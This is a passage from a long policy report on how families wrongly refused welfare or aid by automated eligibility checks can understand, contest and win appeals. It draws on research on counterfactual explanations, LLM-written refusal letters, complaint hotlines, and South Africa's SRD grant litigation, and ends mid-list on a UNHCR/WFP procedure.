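People use counterfactuals for two purposes, and a statement that serves one may be useless for the other. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) uses "recourse" both for helping someone dispute a decision based on wrong data and for helping them get a better decision next time. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates the two. It uses *algorithmic recourse* for finding changes that would improve the next decision, taking the past one as sound, whereas contesting a decision starts from the suspicion that it was wrong.

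Algorithmic recourse suits lending better than aid. A rejected borrower who pays off a debt becomes a safer borrower, so the advice improves both the score and the ability to repay that it is meant to measure. The equivalent advice to a poor family is to sell the motorcycle, which may be how they earn a living. If they follow it, they qualify by becoming poorer. The Fund turned down a vegetable seller in Amman because he had inherited a house. He told Human Rights Watch, "We have to live in a tent for them to accept us."

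How useful a counterfactual is for an appeal depends on what went wrong. Suppose again that the family's floor is really earth, and the agency writes that they would have qualified without the motorcycle. They do own a motorcycle, so they have no reason to suspect an error, and the wrong entry stays in the file. Huang and Grote make the same point about a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt figure. They argue that data errors are haphazard, so the counterfactual a person receives may not mention the faulty entry. Showing people their record and asking whether it is right is easier and more reliable.

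If the entries are correct but the formula misjudges the family, a counterfactual can help more. The father learns that his family would have qualified without the motorcycle, and he knows he is too ill to ride it, which the formula doesn't take into account. Huang and Grote warn that in less obvious cases, people need expert knowledge to see that an explanation doesn't fit them.

Counterfactuals are most useful against an unfair rule. If it's true that Fatima would have qualified had her children been Jordanian, a written statement from the Fund saying so would have confirmed her suspicion. But software built for recourse filters out such statements because it looks for things people can change, and they can't change their sex or their children's nationality. Huang and Grote also note that an agency with something to hide can choose a harmless counterfactual, a practice that other philosophers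 call explanation hacking. Sending every relevant counterfactual is also hard, because n suspect traits produce 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, which is 7 for three traits and 1,023 for ten.

### Four things an appellant needs

Huang and Grote ask only that information be good enough to trigger a review. Freiesleben, Meding and König set a higher standard, which is whether it should reverse the decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), they argue that counterfactuals don't meet it. Applied to aid, their account begins with an agency that pays a household when

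p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ is the data on file, p̂ is the model's estimate of the chance that such a household is poor, and τ is the threshold the agency has chosen. With the true data x and the true probability p, the agency would pay when p(x) > τ. A refusal is wrong on the evidence if these two tests give different answers.

Two nearly identical households score 74 and 76, with a cutoff of 75, and only one gets aid. The refused family says that such similar households should be treated alike. If that is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the mistake may have been paying the neighbour. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that when a counterfactual conflicts with a correct intuition about fair treatment, there is an error somewhere near the person's case, but not necessarily in the case itself. They reach similar results for two other popular explanation tools, LIME and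 Anchors.

They would instead give people four things, including the feature values the model used. If the family can prove that its floor is earth, and correcting the entry changes the result, the agency must reverse its decision or reject its own formula.

Another is evidence that equally good models disagree. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, so the same data and method can yield many models that are equally accurate overall but give different answers about particular people. Suppose that an agency trains 100 such models and 70 refuse a household while 30 accept it. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about this household, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong:

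chance of error ≥ min(share refusing, share accepting) = min(0.70, 0.30) = 0.30

This shows that the case is doubtful, but not that the refusal was wrong, since most of the models still lead to the same decision. An agency could use the number to decide which files a person should review. The number can be calculated for phone-data models and for proxy means tests whose weights come from a survey, but not for a database check, which has no rival models to compare.

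People should also be able to test, a limited number of times, what the model would decide if an entry were different. Huang and Grote propose this too, with a limit because enough queries could let outsiders reconstruct the model or infer private information about the people in its data. They would also have case workers help people choose what to test. For a formula with a dozen weights, publishing the weights would serve the same purpose with less effort. For a model that uses phone data, it is hard to see what a person could usefully enter.

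Finally, people should be able to add information that the model never considered, such as the father's illness. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for ideal models, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. Real agencies have no model that can weigh every fact a person might bring, and Freiesleben and colleagues concede that such cases become a negotiation.

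Their examples are bank loans and exam cheating, and the argument is weaker for rationed aid. A bank gains by lending to a good borrower it had wrongly refused, and whether that person repays doesn't depend on the other applicants. An agency that aids the poorest 57,000 families has to compare them with each other, so each correction means it must spend more or remove another family. The paper also argues that European data-protection law already gives people rights to much of this evidence.

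### When a language model writes the refusal

Agencies can leave the decision to fixed rules and have a language model write the letter, but an accurate letter can still mislead if it leaves out a reason for the refusal. A Jordanian family with a nearly new car and a shop worth 4,000 dinars is disqualified by either one. If the letter mentions only the car, the family may sell it, reapply and be refused again because of the shop.

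In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) tested how often this happens. He turned seven real rule systems into programs that compute the correct decision. Three cover US benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid), and four control access to computer systems. He used 420 invented refusals, half with one ground and half with two or more, and collected 141,750 explanations of them from 20 language models. An explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited could turn the refusal into an approval.

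The five strongest models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, passed 92–99% of the time when asked for a short explanation of a refusal with several grounds. The smallest open models passed 23–70% of the time. More grounds made the task harder, and the strongest models averaged 84% when a refusal had four or more independent grounds. Across all the models, when an explanation gave one true reason in full, a person who acted on it would still have been refused 37% of the time.

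Asking a model to tell the person exactly what to change didn't help the three small models tested, and their specific advice worked only 17–21% of the time. Adding one sentence that asked for every rule behind the refusal raised the pass rate of all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Giving the three small models the complete list of reasons, which an agency can compute from its own rules, brought their average to 95%.

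The usual quality check, asking other language models whether the reasons are correct, misses many bad explanations. The models Arunkumar asked approved 84–89% of the explanations, including many that failed his test. When he asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, the best model separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.97).

His cases were synthetic combinations of facts with simplified rules, and no real applicants read the letters. A language model extracted the cited facts from each explanation, though its results agreed closely with a sample he labelled himself. He also found that many refusals rest on facts an applicant can't reasonably change, including 45% of the possible food assistance refusals with several grounds and 86% of those in public housing. A useful letter would tell these applicants so, but he did not measure whether the models'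 letters did.

### Does disclosure invite cheating?

Agencies that keep their formulas secret often argue that people who know the rules will manipulate their answers. The best-known evidence comes from Colombia's Sisbén, a poverty score based on household interviews. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores at the eligibility cutoff when the government released the scoring formula to local officials. The break was larger in towns with more competitive mayoral elections.

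This is good evidence against giving the formula to officials who control the interviews and want votes, but weaker evidence against giving applicants their own results. Showing families their entries would also provide a check on the officials, though only against entries that make a family look too well off.

Secrecy doesn't prevent manipulation either. In the Jordanian village of Burbaita, people guessed that owning a car counted against them and registered their cars in someone else's name. One community activist told Human Rights Watch that he had six or seven of his neighbours' cars in his name. The owners needed them to carry water and food, so some of these false records may have corrected the formula's mistakes. Huang and Grote raise the related concern that better-off people tend to be better placed to exploit what they learn about a model through disclosure.

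Designers can also build a model that accounts for people changing their behaviour in response to it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this in Kenya with a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones. They paid participants to change particular habits to learn how hard each was to fake, then built decision rules that relied less on the easily faked ones. When participants knew the rules and could earn money by changing their behaviour, these rules outperformed standard machine-learning ones. The drawback is that easily faked habits may be good signs of poverty among people who aren't faking them.

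A middle course is to show each family its own entries, score and cutoff but keep the weights secret. However, people could work out the weights of a short formula. Togo's proxy means test has twelve weights and a constant, so anyone who collected thirteen sufficiently different notices with exact scores could solve for all of them. An agency that gives people exact scores should assume that the formula will become public, and rely on checking the answers through home visits or against other records. Jordan's Fund already checks answers in both ways.

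## Getting wrongly excluded people to file an appeal

A family that knows it was refused still has to tell someone who can act on it. In *Social Accountability in the Delivery of Social Protection*, Ayliffe, Aslam and Schjødt (2017) report that most cash programmes have a channel for this, at least on paper, but they found little reliable evidence of what these channels achieve. Some programmes report settling tens of thousands of complaints a year, but programmes differ in what they count as a complaint and when they consider one resolved.

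### Six ways to complain

Channels for filing an appeal differ in how much of the applicant's time and money they take, whom they fail to reach, and what record they leave. The record matters because an applicant may need to prove that she met the deadline, and an agency can't count complaints that nobody wrote down.

| Channel | Cost to the applicant | Who has trouble using it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
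| Hotline | Free or the price of a call, plus time on hold | People without a phone or a language in common with the operator | The operator's notes, and nothing about the problem if nobody answers |
| Text message | Little or nothing | People who can't write, or whose case is complicated | Dated, in the applicant's own words |
| Website or social media | Mobile data and a smartphone | Most of the poorest | Good, if the site issues a case number |
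| Office | A journey and perhaps a day's earnings | People who live far away, are ill or care for others | A form, and a copy if the clerk gives one |
| Village agent or committee | Little money, perhaps a favour owed | People on bad terms with the agent | Often none until the agent passes the case on |
| Complaint box | A walk and a sheet of paper | People who can't write | No date and no receipt |

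Ayliffe and colleagues found that marginalised people strongly prefer to deal with someone face to face, but the poorest also have the most trouble finding the time and money to do so. A village agent saves applicants the trip, but the agent's interests may conflict with theirs. A committee that helped choose the recipients, for example, has little reason to pass on complaints about its choices.

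Local channels also can't change decisions that a ministry makes nationally. A village committee can confirm that a family has an earth floor, but it can't correct the family's entry in a central database or change how much weight a formula gives to owning a motorcycle, so it needs a working connection to the people who can.

### What Novissi's hotline could do

Novissi ran during a pandemic, so its designers avoided face-to-face contact. *Novissi Togo* (Lawson, Koudeka and colleagues, 2023), a joint case study by Togo's government and the World Bank, describes a toll-free number that took complaints about any stage, from registration to payment. Operators worked from a list of common questions. People could also send feedback through the phone menu they had used to register. Staff called applicants who needed more help with the questionnaire, according to the International Budget Partnership's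 *Togo's Gender-Sensitive Cash-Transfer Program*.

Complaints could change the programme. Early on, the call centre received reports of people trying to register fraudulently. Voter rolls from the February election were still posted at some polling stations, so anyone could copy a stranger's number. In response, the ministry added the card's security code to the registration menu.

The hotline did less for people the model had not selected. In Lawson and colleagues' process chart for the rural phase, someone who has heard nothing calls the operator, who explains that they might still be considered later. The chart has no step for checking the caller's case. In that phase, 519,972 people registered and the programme paid 138,531, so about 381,000 received nothing. Nobody knows how many of them were poor enough to qualify.

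The programme prepared a daily report of complaints received, processed and resolved, but Togo does not appear to have published the totals. Without them, outsiders can't tell how many callers disputed a refusal rather than a late payment, or whether any who disputed a refusal then got money. The programmes in Kinshasa and Malawi that used phone data to select recipients don't seem to have public complaint totals either.

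Two other parts of Novissi could have supported appeals. The registration menu logged the difficulties people had, so the ministry had a record of failed attempts by people who may never have complained. Debenedetti also describes postal workers in marked vests who went to local markets to turn mobile money into cash. They could have taken complaints in person, but their job was only to give information and pay people.

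### A million complaints in the Philippines

Much better records exist for the Pantawid Pamilyang Pilipino Program, or 4Ps, the Philippine cash transfer that selects families with a proxy means test. It has paid about four million households in most years since 2013. Melad (2023), in *From Complaints to Opportunities*, analysed 1.2 million complaints from 2014 to 2022 and added yearly counts back to 2010, for a total of about 1.5 million. The main types were:

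| Complaint | Share of cases, 2014–2022 | Median days to resolve | Resolved within the official limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment missing or wrong | 46.0% | 16 | 85% |
| Request to join the programme | 16.7% | 33 | 32% |
| Cash card problem | 13.0% | 8 | 82% |
| Misconduct by a recipient | 7.8% | 11 | 67% |
| Report that a recipient isn't poor | 1.8% | 19 | 49% |
| Request for reinstatement | 1.4% | 14 | 75% |

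Another 13% fell under "others", and most of those were about different programmes altogether.

Payments and cash cards, which matter only to people already in the programme, made up 59% of cases. Requests to join are the closest thing in these records to an appeal against exclusion, and they took longest to settle. Together with requests for reinstatement, they made up 40% of complaints in 2014, about 1% a year from 2016 to 2018, and 63% in 2022. The number of poor families outside the programme can't have changed that much; people complained when they had some chance of getting in. Melad attributes the fall to a freeze on new registrations in 2016 and to the programme running out of eligible households from its first poverty survey. In 2022, about 50,000 requests for reassessment under a new survey came from a single region.

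According to the records, staff had resolved every complaint from 2014 to 2020 by May 2023. But for a request to join, "resolved" can mean that staff endorsed the household for registration, or only that they referred it to another programme or to the separate office that runs the poverty test. An earlier World Bank study, which Melad summarises, found that a wrongly excluded household could wait years for the next assessment, because assessments came about every five years. About 410,000 case files don't record how the case was resolved. The records therefore can't be used to calculate a catch rate, or even an overturn rate.

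Most people complained in person. Paper grievance forms accounted for 65% of cases, and Melad thinks people mostly handed them to frontline staff. Another 18% came from people who walked into an office, and 7% from desks set up where the programme handed out cash. Phone, text, email, social media and post together accounted for about 11%. Remote channels may still be useful to excluded families, because most complaints came from recipients, who meet programme staff regularly. A programme can also easily lose a channel without meaning to. In focus groups in 2019 and 2020, some recipients said they had not seen a grievance desk since the programme gave them cash cards.

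The software that stored the complaints failed in the second quarter of 2016 and stayed down for the rest of the year, so staff couldn't enter or manage cases properly. The programme recorded 67,557 complaints that year, compared with 106,530 in 2015 and 122,386 in 2017. Melad blames the drop mainly on the failure, but the yearly shares suggest that requests to join account for about 28,000 of the drop of 39,000, and registration froze in the same year. The rebound in 2017 is better evidence of the outage's effect, because other complaints nearly doubled while requests to join remained rare.

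The share of complaints resolved by the end of the year rose from 79% in 2015 to 95% in 2016. One possible reason is that complaints missing from the system couldn't count as unresolved. The system broke down in 2016, but an official looking only at the statistics would have seen fewer complaints and faster answers that year.

### When nobody answers the phone

A court case in Missouri produced unusually detailed records of an overloaded hotline for SNAP, the US federal food assistance programme once called food stamps. Applicants must complete an interview within 30 days, and Missouri told them to phone in for it instead of giving them appointments. In one month of 2023, about half of all refusals were for a missed interview. A federal judge found that the state had violated applicants' right to a fair procedure. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) uses the call records from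 the case to model what went wrong.

One of the four call centres had 52 workers, who took about 22 minutes per call over a nine-hour day:

calls the staff could take = 52 × 540 ÷ 21.9 ≈ 1,280 a day

Of about 2,930 calls, over half could not have gotten through no matter how long the callers waited. Callers who did get through typically waited nearly two hours.

The usual formula for staffing a call centre, Erlang-A, assumes that a caller who hangs up never calls back, so hanging up shortens the queue. But people who need food assistance have nowhere else to go, so they call back. One plaintiff in the case called ten times in three days. Callers also had to phone again when a worker asked for more documents, and recipients had to renew every six months. By the model's estimate, only about 620 of the 2,930 daily calls came from people newly seeking benefits. The staff could easily have handled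 those calls alone, but the others overwhelmed them.

This changes how many workers an agency needs. Bringing the average wait at that centre below a minute would take 125 workers according to Erlang-A and 194 according to the new model. The state had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to answer most calls within two minutes. Daw and colleagues calculate that it could reach a similar result with no extra staff by making calls 75% shorter, or by having recipients renew once a year. With 50 extra workers, halving the length of calls would be enough.

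These staffing numbers are rough. The court records don't show who redialled, so the researchers had to assume how quickly people gave up and tried again. At the centre described above, the model's estimate of the time to reach a worker was off by 27 minutes on average. The model also can't predict whether a particular person would get through within 30 days. The finding that redialling makes congestion worse is more reliable, since it depends much less on the exact assumptions.

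Missouri's callers were applying for aid, but an appeal hotline would face the same problem because refused families also have no alternative. If an agency sends 100,000 refusals on one day, all with the same phone number, the line will probably jam, with callers who can't get through calling again and making it worse. Sending the refusals in weekly batches would help.

If only two-thirds of the households that tried to appeal got through, the catch rate in the invented district would fall from 7.2% to 4.8%. The overturn rate would stay at 27% as long as rightly refused households got through at the same rate, so the agency would see nothing wrong with the decisions in its case files.

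### Does a hurdle keep out the right people?

Some economists argue that making aid a little difficult to get can improve who receives it. They call such a difficulty an *ordeal*. A day in a queue costs a well-paid person a day's good wages and costs a poor person much less, so the people who need the aid least should give up first. In simple terms, a person tries when

p × B > c

where p is the chance of success, B is how much the aid would be worth to that person, and c is the cost of trying. An ordeal raises c. It improves selection if poor people still find it worthwhile, because the aid is worth more to them, their chance of success is higher or their time is cheaper.

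Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Targeting*, compared two ways of enrolling households in Program Keluarga Harapan, Indonesia's cash transfer for very poor families, across 400 villages. In some villages, officials visited households on a list of candidates and gave them an asset test. In others, households had to go to a registration site and ask for the same test. Recipients in the second group of villages were poorer, with consumption about a fifth lower. Moving the site farther away or requiring both spouses to come did not improve selection further.

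Most of the gain came from better-off people who stayed at home. They expected to fail the test, so a small burden was enough to deter them. The result therefore depended on the test, which poor people were more likely to pass.

Appeals are different because everyone who might appeal has already failed the test. The formula rejected the Zambian couple, apparently because of their solid old house. If reviewers could only rerun the formula, the couple would have almost no chance of winning, and an appeal wouldn't be worth even the bus fare. The ordeal of appealing would then deter the people the formula misjudged, however poor they are. It does less harm to a family that can see a wrong entry on its notice and knows that a reviewer will correct it.

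Findings on who gives up on benefit applications in the United States are mixed. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied about 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for SNAP but weren't enrolled. Over nine months, 6% of those left alone enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received information and 18% of those who also got help with the application. Those who enrolled because of the information or help were healthier and received smaller benefits than those who enrolled unaided. To that extent, the difficulty of applying had screened out people with less need, as the theory predicts, though they still qualified for the aid.

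Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, found the opposite pattern when the US government closed local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10% but the number of recipients fell by 16%, so the closures disproportionately kept out people who would have qualified. The losses were largest among people with little education. Crowding at the remaining offices seemed to matter more than longer journeys, much as in Missouri.

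Studies that Daw and colleagues cite also found that the timing of interviews matters. When SNAP recipients had less time to reschedule a renewal interview, more of them lost their benefits, including people who were eligible. In Los Angeles, letting applicants choose when to phone raised approvals by 6%. Missouri had also let applicants choose when to phone, but this helps little unless someone answers. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued that the US government also could not rely on appeals to find mistakes in its disability insurance programme, because burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of them.

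### Help with filing

Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) ran the best-known experiment on legal help with benefit appeals, reported in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*. They randomly chose which of 207 people who had asked a Harvard clinic for help with unemployment benefit disputes would be offered representation by law students. The offer had no statistically detectable effect on whether people won, and it delayed the decisions.

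The experiment does not show that help is useless. Many people who got no offer found a representative elsewhere, which made the two groups more alike. The judges also questioned the parties, so a claimant without a lawyer could still get the facts out. Most importantly for aid programmes, everyone in the study had already looked for a lawyer. The experiment measured help with arguing a case, whereas most of the wrongly excluded people in the invented district never got as far as having a case.

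The Pennsylvania experiment is closer to that problem, though it concerned applications rather than appeals. Information alone raised enrolment by five percentage points, and help with the forms and documents added another seven. If appeals work similarly, an agency that sends clear refusal notices but offers no help with replying may be missing more than half of the possible gain.

In poor countries, people who need help with an appeal are more likely to get it from a neighbour than a lawyer. UNICEF's *Complaints handling system improves social cash transfer operations* describes an elderly Malawian woman who had taken in two more grandchildren and waited months for the government's cash programme to add them to her file. A local grievance committee took up her case with the district welfare office, which updated the record. This is a single success story from an organisation that supports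 such programmes, and the woman was already a recipient with a file, which a family that was never selected may not have.

Helpers also have some power because they know more than the people they help. In the Philippine focus groups, the recipients who understood the complaints process were usually "parent leaders", whom other recipients relied on for information. Ayliffe and colleagues recommend giving poor people information directly and holding helpers accountable for how well they represent them. Even Novissi's fully digital registration depended on informal help. According to early interviews that Lawson and colleagues report, relatives and friends helped many applicants get through the phone menu.

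Language models can now do part of this work. In the United States, free services such as Fight Health Insurance draft appeals against refused medical claims. A similar tool for aid applicants could turn a spoken account in a local language into a letter that an official can use. But its usefulness would depend on the refusal notice. If the notice gives no reason, there is little for the appeal to address. If it gives only one of two reasons, the family may successfully challenge that reason and still be disqualified, as in Arunkumar's tests of refusal letters.

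Software that drafts appeal letters would also make it easier to file hopeless appeals. In the invented district, 5,000 more hopeless appeals would raise the caseload from 4,000 to 9,000. Unless the agency hired more reviewers, families with good cases would wait longer. It might be better for the software to read each entry in the file back to the family, ask whether it is right, and send the reviewer only the disputed entries with any evidence. Reviewers would then spend less time on each case, and families wouldn't need to know how to argue.

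## Deciding the appeal: what evidence counts and who judges it

An agency can decide an appeal either by a *rerun*, which repeats the original automated check on the same sources, or by a *fresh review*, in which a person decides the case again using evidence that the first decision did not consider. A rerun costs almost nothing, but it can change the result only if the source data have changed since the first check. A fresh review can catch many more errors, but someone has to gather and read the evidence.

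Suppose a check wrongly refuses one in three eligible people. A second, independent check with the same error rate would correct two-thirds of those mistakes. Rerunning the first check on the same records would correct none of them, however often people appeal.

### South Africa's monthly checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as pandemic aid for unemployed adults. It is now open to people aged 18 to 59 with little or no income, and it pays R370 a month. Applicants must be living on no more than R624 a month. When the government set that limit in 2022, it was in line with the official food poverty line, which is roughly what a person needs for food alone. The food poverty line is now R855, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*.

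The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks applicants by computer every month, applying fixed rules to records without a trained model. The regulations call these checks a "proxy means test", but they don't estimate poverty from signs such as roofing or livestock.

One set of checks looks for the applicant's name in government databases, including the population register, the tax service, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. The other uses information from the banks to check how much money reached the applicant's account that month. The system refuses the grant if the total is over R624. When the two kinds of check disagree, the system follows the bank check.

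Judge Twala, who later heard a challenge to these rules in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), found both kinds of check unreliable. Both sides accepted that people stay on the databases after they have stopped receiving anything. The bank check counts every deposit as income, whatever it was for. If a man earns R1,300 and sends R650 of it to his sister, the check counts R1,950 of income between them, and the sister fails.

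For *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (2025), Howson, Baduza and colleagues asked people who had failed the bank check what the money was. Of the 230 payments they classified, 68 were one-off donations that may have come from within the household, 51 were money the person was holding for somebody else, and only 31 were pay for work. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for church members and sometimes had them pay into her child's account. The explanations are the respondents' own, and the researchers work for the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two organisations that brought the court case, but a bank total still doesn't show which payments are wages.

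A refused applicant has 90 days to appeal online. Under the regulations, the appellant "may not submit any evidence or information" that was not part of the original application. Because the application form accepts only answers to its questions, an applicant cannot submit a bank statement with an explanation of each deposit, either when applying or on appeal.

Suppose the mother's customers paid R700 into her child's account in March. The application fails the first check because R700 is above the R624 limit, and the appeal repeats the same comparison. Database errors are a little easier to fix, because an applicant can ask the unemployment fund to correct its records and then appeal. This difference may explain why appeals against failed bank checks were much less likely to succeed than others, as Howson and colleagues report.

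For some months from August 2021, the appeal tested something the first check did not, because the government applied an income limit (R595 at the time) only on appeal. Even then, applicants could not submit new evidence. A second automated test can catch some errors if it uses a different data source from the first.

### About a million appeals a month

The Department of Social Development told The Citizen that it had approved about 2% of roughly 10 million appeals, and about 112,000 in the last financial year. The article is undated but appeared after the grant rose to R370 in April 2024. If all 10 million appeals came in that year, 112,000 approvals would be only 1.1% of them, not 2%. In court in August 2026, Jason Brickhill, the lawyer for the organisations challenging the rules, said there were a million appeals a month and 99% failed. That would mean about 120,000 successes a year,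 close to the department's figure.

John Mokoele, the department's director of social assistance appeals, took the low success rate as a sign that the checks were thorough. He said most appellants now realised that "even appealing may not yield positive results". An accurate system would reject most appeals if most appellants were ineligible, but we can't tell from the rate whether they were.

The best-known estimate of wrongful refusals comes from an October 2021 report by researchers at the Southern Africa Labour and Development Research Unit and a National Treasury team. It put the "false rejection rate" at 35%, or about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. This is an exclusion error rate, measured as a share of eligible people rather than of refusals. The researchers didn't count individual cases but inferred the rate from officials' statements that the unemployment data were one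 to two years old, and from how often South Africans move in and out of work. The estimate also predates the present rules, under which the bank check decides most cases.

The 112,000 successful appeals equal about 2.5% of the 4.5 million wrongful refusals. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures cover different years and one person may have won several monthly appeals. Even if there were only one million wrongful refusals, appeals would have corrected no more than about 11% of them.

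Howson and colleagues surveyed people below the upper poverty line who had missed the grant in at least one of three months from December 2023 to February 2024. Among respondents who had applied, 84% had appealed at least once, and only 5.3% had ever won. The survey left out anyone who had won an appeal and then received every payment, so it probably understates how often people win. For the same reason, its finding that 71.7% of the sample were wrongly excluded is not a national rate. Respondents were also younger and better educated than applicants in general, and the researchers judged eligibility from self-reported incomes.

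Some people thought appealing was pointless, and one told the interviewers, "The appeal doesn't change anything." Most people appealed anyway, which fits the earlier point about ordeals, since an online form takes so little effort that even a tiny chance of success makes it worthwhile. People with patchy internet access, or who had applied on someone else's phone, were less likely to appeal.

### The judgment, and the state's defence

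In January 2025, Twala ruled that the database checks, the bank check and the ban on new evidence were unconstitutional. Correcting the regulation on evidence only required deleting "not" from "may not". He also defined income as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. Under that definition, a one-off gift or the sewing money would no longer count.

The state's lawyers had already conceded that the appeal process was too narrow and would have to become a complete rehearing that accepted further evidence. The National Treasury then relied on this future appeal to defend the rest of the system. It argued that public money needs safeguards against fraud, that no other method proves income as reliably as checking with the banks, and that the wider appeal would correct wrongful refusals and resolve conflicts between the sources.

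Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary, but he didn't accept that a better appeal would be enough. Even a full rehearing takes time, and the applicant goes without the grant in the meantime, which is a strong objection when the grant pays for this month's food. A wider appeal also wouldn't help people who never file one. His harsher finding was that officials kept the checks in order to reduce the number of recipients. The state denies this, though the grant's capped budget gives the suspicion some basis.

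The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the state's appeal on 25 August 2026. *South Africa* (Damons, 2026), a GroundUp news report on the hearing, gives the state's main practical argument as made by its lawyer, Herman van Eeden. He said that about 15 million people are on the grant's system and that replacing the automated process with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". He acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have their information corrected.

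Van Eeden's route helps only people whose database entry is wrong, and only if they can find the right office and get it to act before the deadline. Twala had called it absurd to make applicants responsible for updating the government's own records. The route doesn't help the family with the sewing money, because the bank reported their deposit correctly and there is nothing to correct.

Van Eeden also said that the agency tells refused applicants why. In the survey, the reason given for 71% of rejections was "alternative income source identified", which doesn't identify the deposit that led to the refusal. The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case as a friend of the court, argued that an automated decision about survival support requires individual reasons that a person can understand.

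The court had still not ruled by 25 November, and the government was waiting for the judgment before finalising a permanent income support policy (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The SRD grant now runs until March 2028.

### What happens when reviewers see more

British benefit tribunals are nearly the opposite of South Africa's system. Their largest group of cases concerns the personal independence payment (PIP), a benefit for disabled people. Officials decide each claim, usually after an assessment, and no algorithm ranks the claimants. A claimant who disagrees must first ask for a "mandatory reconsideration" by a different official. The claimant can then go to a tribunal, where a judge, often sitting with experts such as doctors, can consider the facts again.

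*What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* (Rizzotti and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that 65% of PIP appeals succeeded in the year to March 2026, down from 76% six years earlier. Officials turned down 74% of requests for reconsideration in 2025–26, up from 66%.

Only 44% of the people whom officials turned down went on to appeal to the tribunal. The rest gave up, and nobody knows how they would have fared. They make up around 30–40% of everyone who asks for a reconsideration. The rate at which the tribunal overturns decisions exaggerates how often officials are wrong if people with weak cases give up first, but it may hide some of the worst mistakes if those who give up are the sickest.

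Programmes that use a proxy means test sometimes offer a repeat survey, as the Philippines does, or a home visit. If the visitor may correct the answers but not override the formula, this fresh review can't help a family that the formula misjudges even when the answers are right.

A repeat survey also brings in some people by luck. Interviews vary, because people forget things and different family members answer the door. If any single interview has a 20% chance of scoring a particular family below the cutoff, one interview admits that family 20% of the time, and two chances admit it 36% of the time:

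1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36

This helps some poor families whom the formula scores wrongly, but also better-off families who ask for another interview. An agency could limit the effect by averaging the two scores unless the new interviewer can identify which earlier answer was wrong.

### Why an overturn rate doesn't measure accuracy

In New Zealand, the success rate of challenges to benefit decisions depends on which stages of review are counted. Ministry staff first review a disputed decision, and a Benefits Review Committee hears the cases that remain. In the Ministry of Social Development's *Official Information Act request* (2025), a published reply to a request for records, the ministry says it resolved 7,068 reviews in the year to June 2025. These concern ordinary benefit decisions, such as cancelling a payment or setting its rate, rather than poverty scores. Staff overturned 2,281 decisions,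 and claimants withdrew 2,987 requests. The committees decided 1,716 cases, changing 137 decisions partly and 157 completely.

| What counts as the overturn rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned by staff, out of all resolved reviews | 2,281 ÷ 7,068 | 32% |
| Changed by a committee, out of the cases it decided | 294 ÷ 1,716 | 17% |
| Changed at either stage, out of all resolved reviews | 2,575 ÷ 7,068 | 36% |
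| Changed at either stage, leaving out withdrawn requests | 2,575 ÷ 4,081 | 63% |

A newspaper could report any of these figures as the rate at which people win their appeals. The committees' 17% looks low because staff have already corrected the clearest mistakes. The 63% looks high because it leaves out people who withdrew, some of whom may have given up on good cases.

The number of decisions that staff overturn on internal review shows that they are willing to change decisions. The ministry also takes it as evidence that internal review is working well. But people challenge fewer than 0.05% of the around 13 million decisions a year that carry a right of review, and the ministry's figures don't measure the accuracy of the rest.

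The British figures need the same caution. If officials decided about as many PIP claims in 2025–26 as they received, they refused roughly 530,000. At most about 56,000 of the 86,820 appeals succeeded, and some of those came from people who already had an award and wanted a higher one. Appeals therefore changed no more than about a tenth of the refusals. The 65% success rate is compatible with most refusals being right, and also with many being wrong but unchallenged.

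Another British tribunal, which hears disputes over support for children with special educational needs, has a 99% success rate for families. That figure counts partial wins and cases where the council gave in before a decision, and leaves out appeals that families withdrew. It does not mean that councils get 99% of their decisions wrong.

A more accurate agency can have a higher overturn rate. Suppose agency A wrongly refuses 500 of 10,000 rejected households, explains each refusal clearly and reviews each appeal afresh. Three hundred households appeal, nearly all with good cases, and 270 win. Agency B wrongly refuses 5,000 of its 10,000, gives no reasons and decides appeals by rerunning the same check. Five thousand households appeal and 50 win. The overturn rate is 90% at agency A and 1% at agency B, although agency B made ten times as many mistakes.

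Appeals could succeed 1% of the time at both kinds of agency, but a direct test can tell them apart. South Africa could draw 1,000 refused appeals at random, give a panel the appellants' bank statements and explanations, and count how many refusals the panel would reverse. If it reversed 1%, the rerun would be working well. If it reversed 30%, about 300,000 of every million monthly appeals would be wrongly refused.

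### The refugee agencies' procedure, step by step

UNHCR and WFP have a procedure for refugees who dispute how much aid they get. It goes further than a rerun but is narrower than an open-ended review. The aid programme sorts households into categories, and the neediest category gets the most. The programmes in Uganda and Mauritania sorted households with a weighted index. Rwanda's used a published list of criteria, and in Niger community committees applied the criteria themselves. None of the four programmes used a trained model.

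The procedure that UNHCR and WFP recommend runs as follows:

1. The agencies tell each household its category, ideally three to six months before changing its aid.
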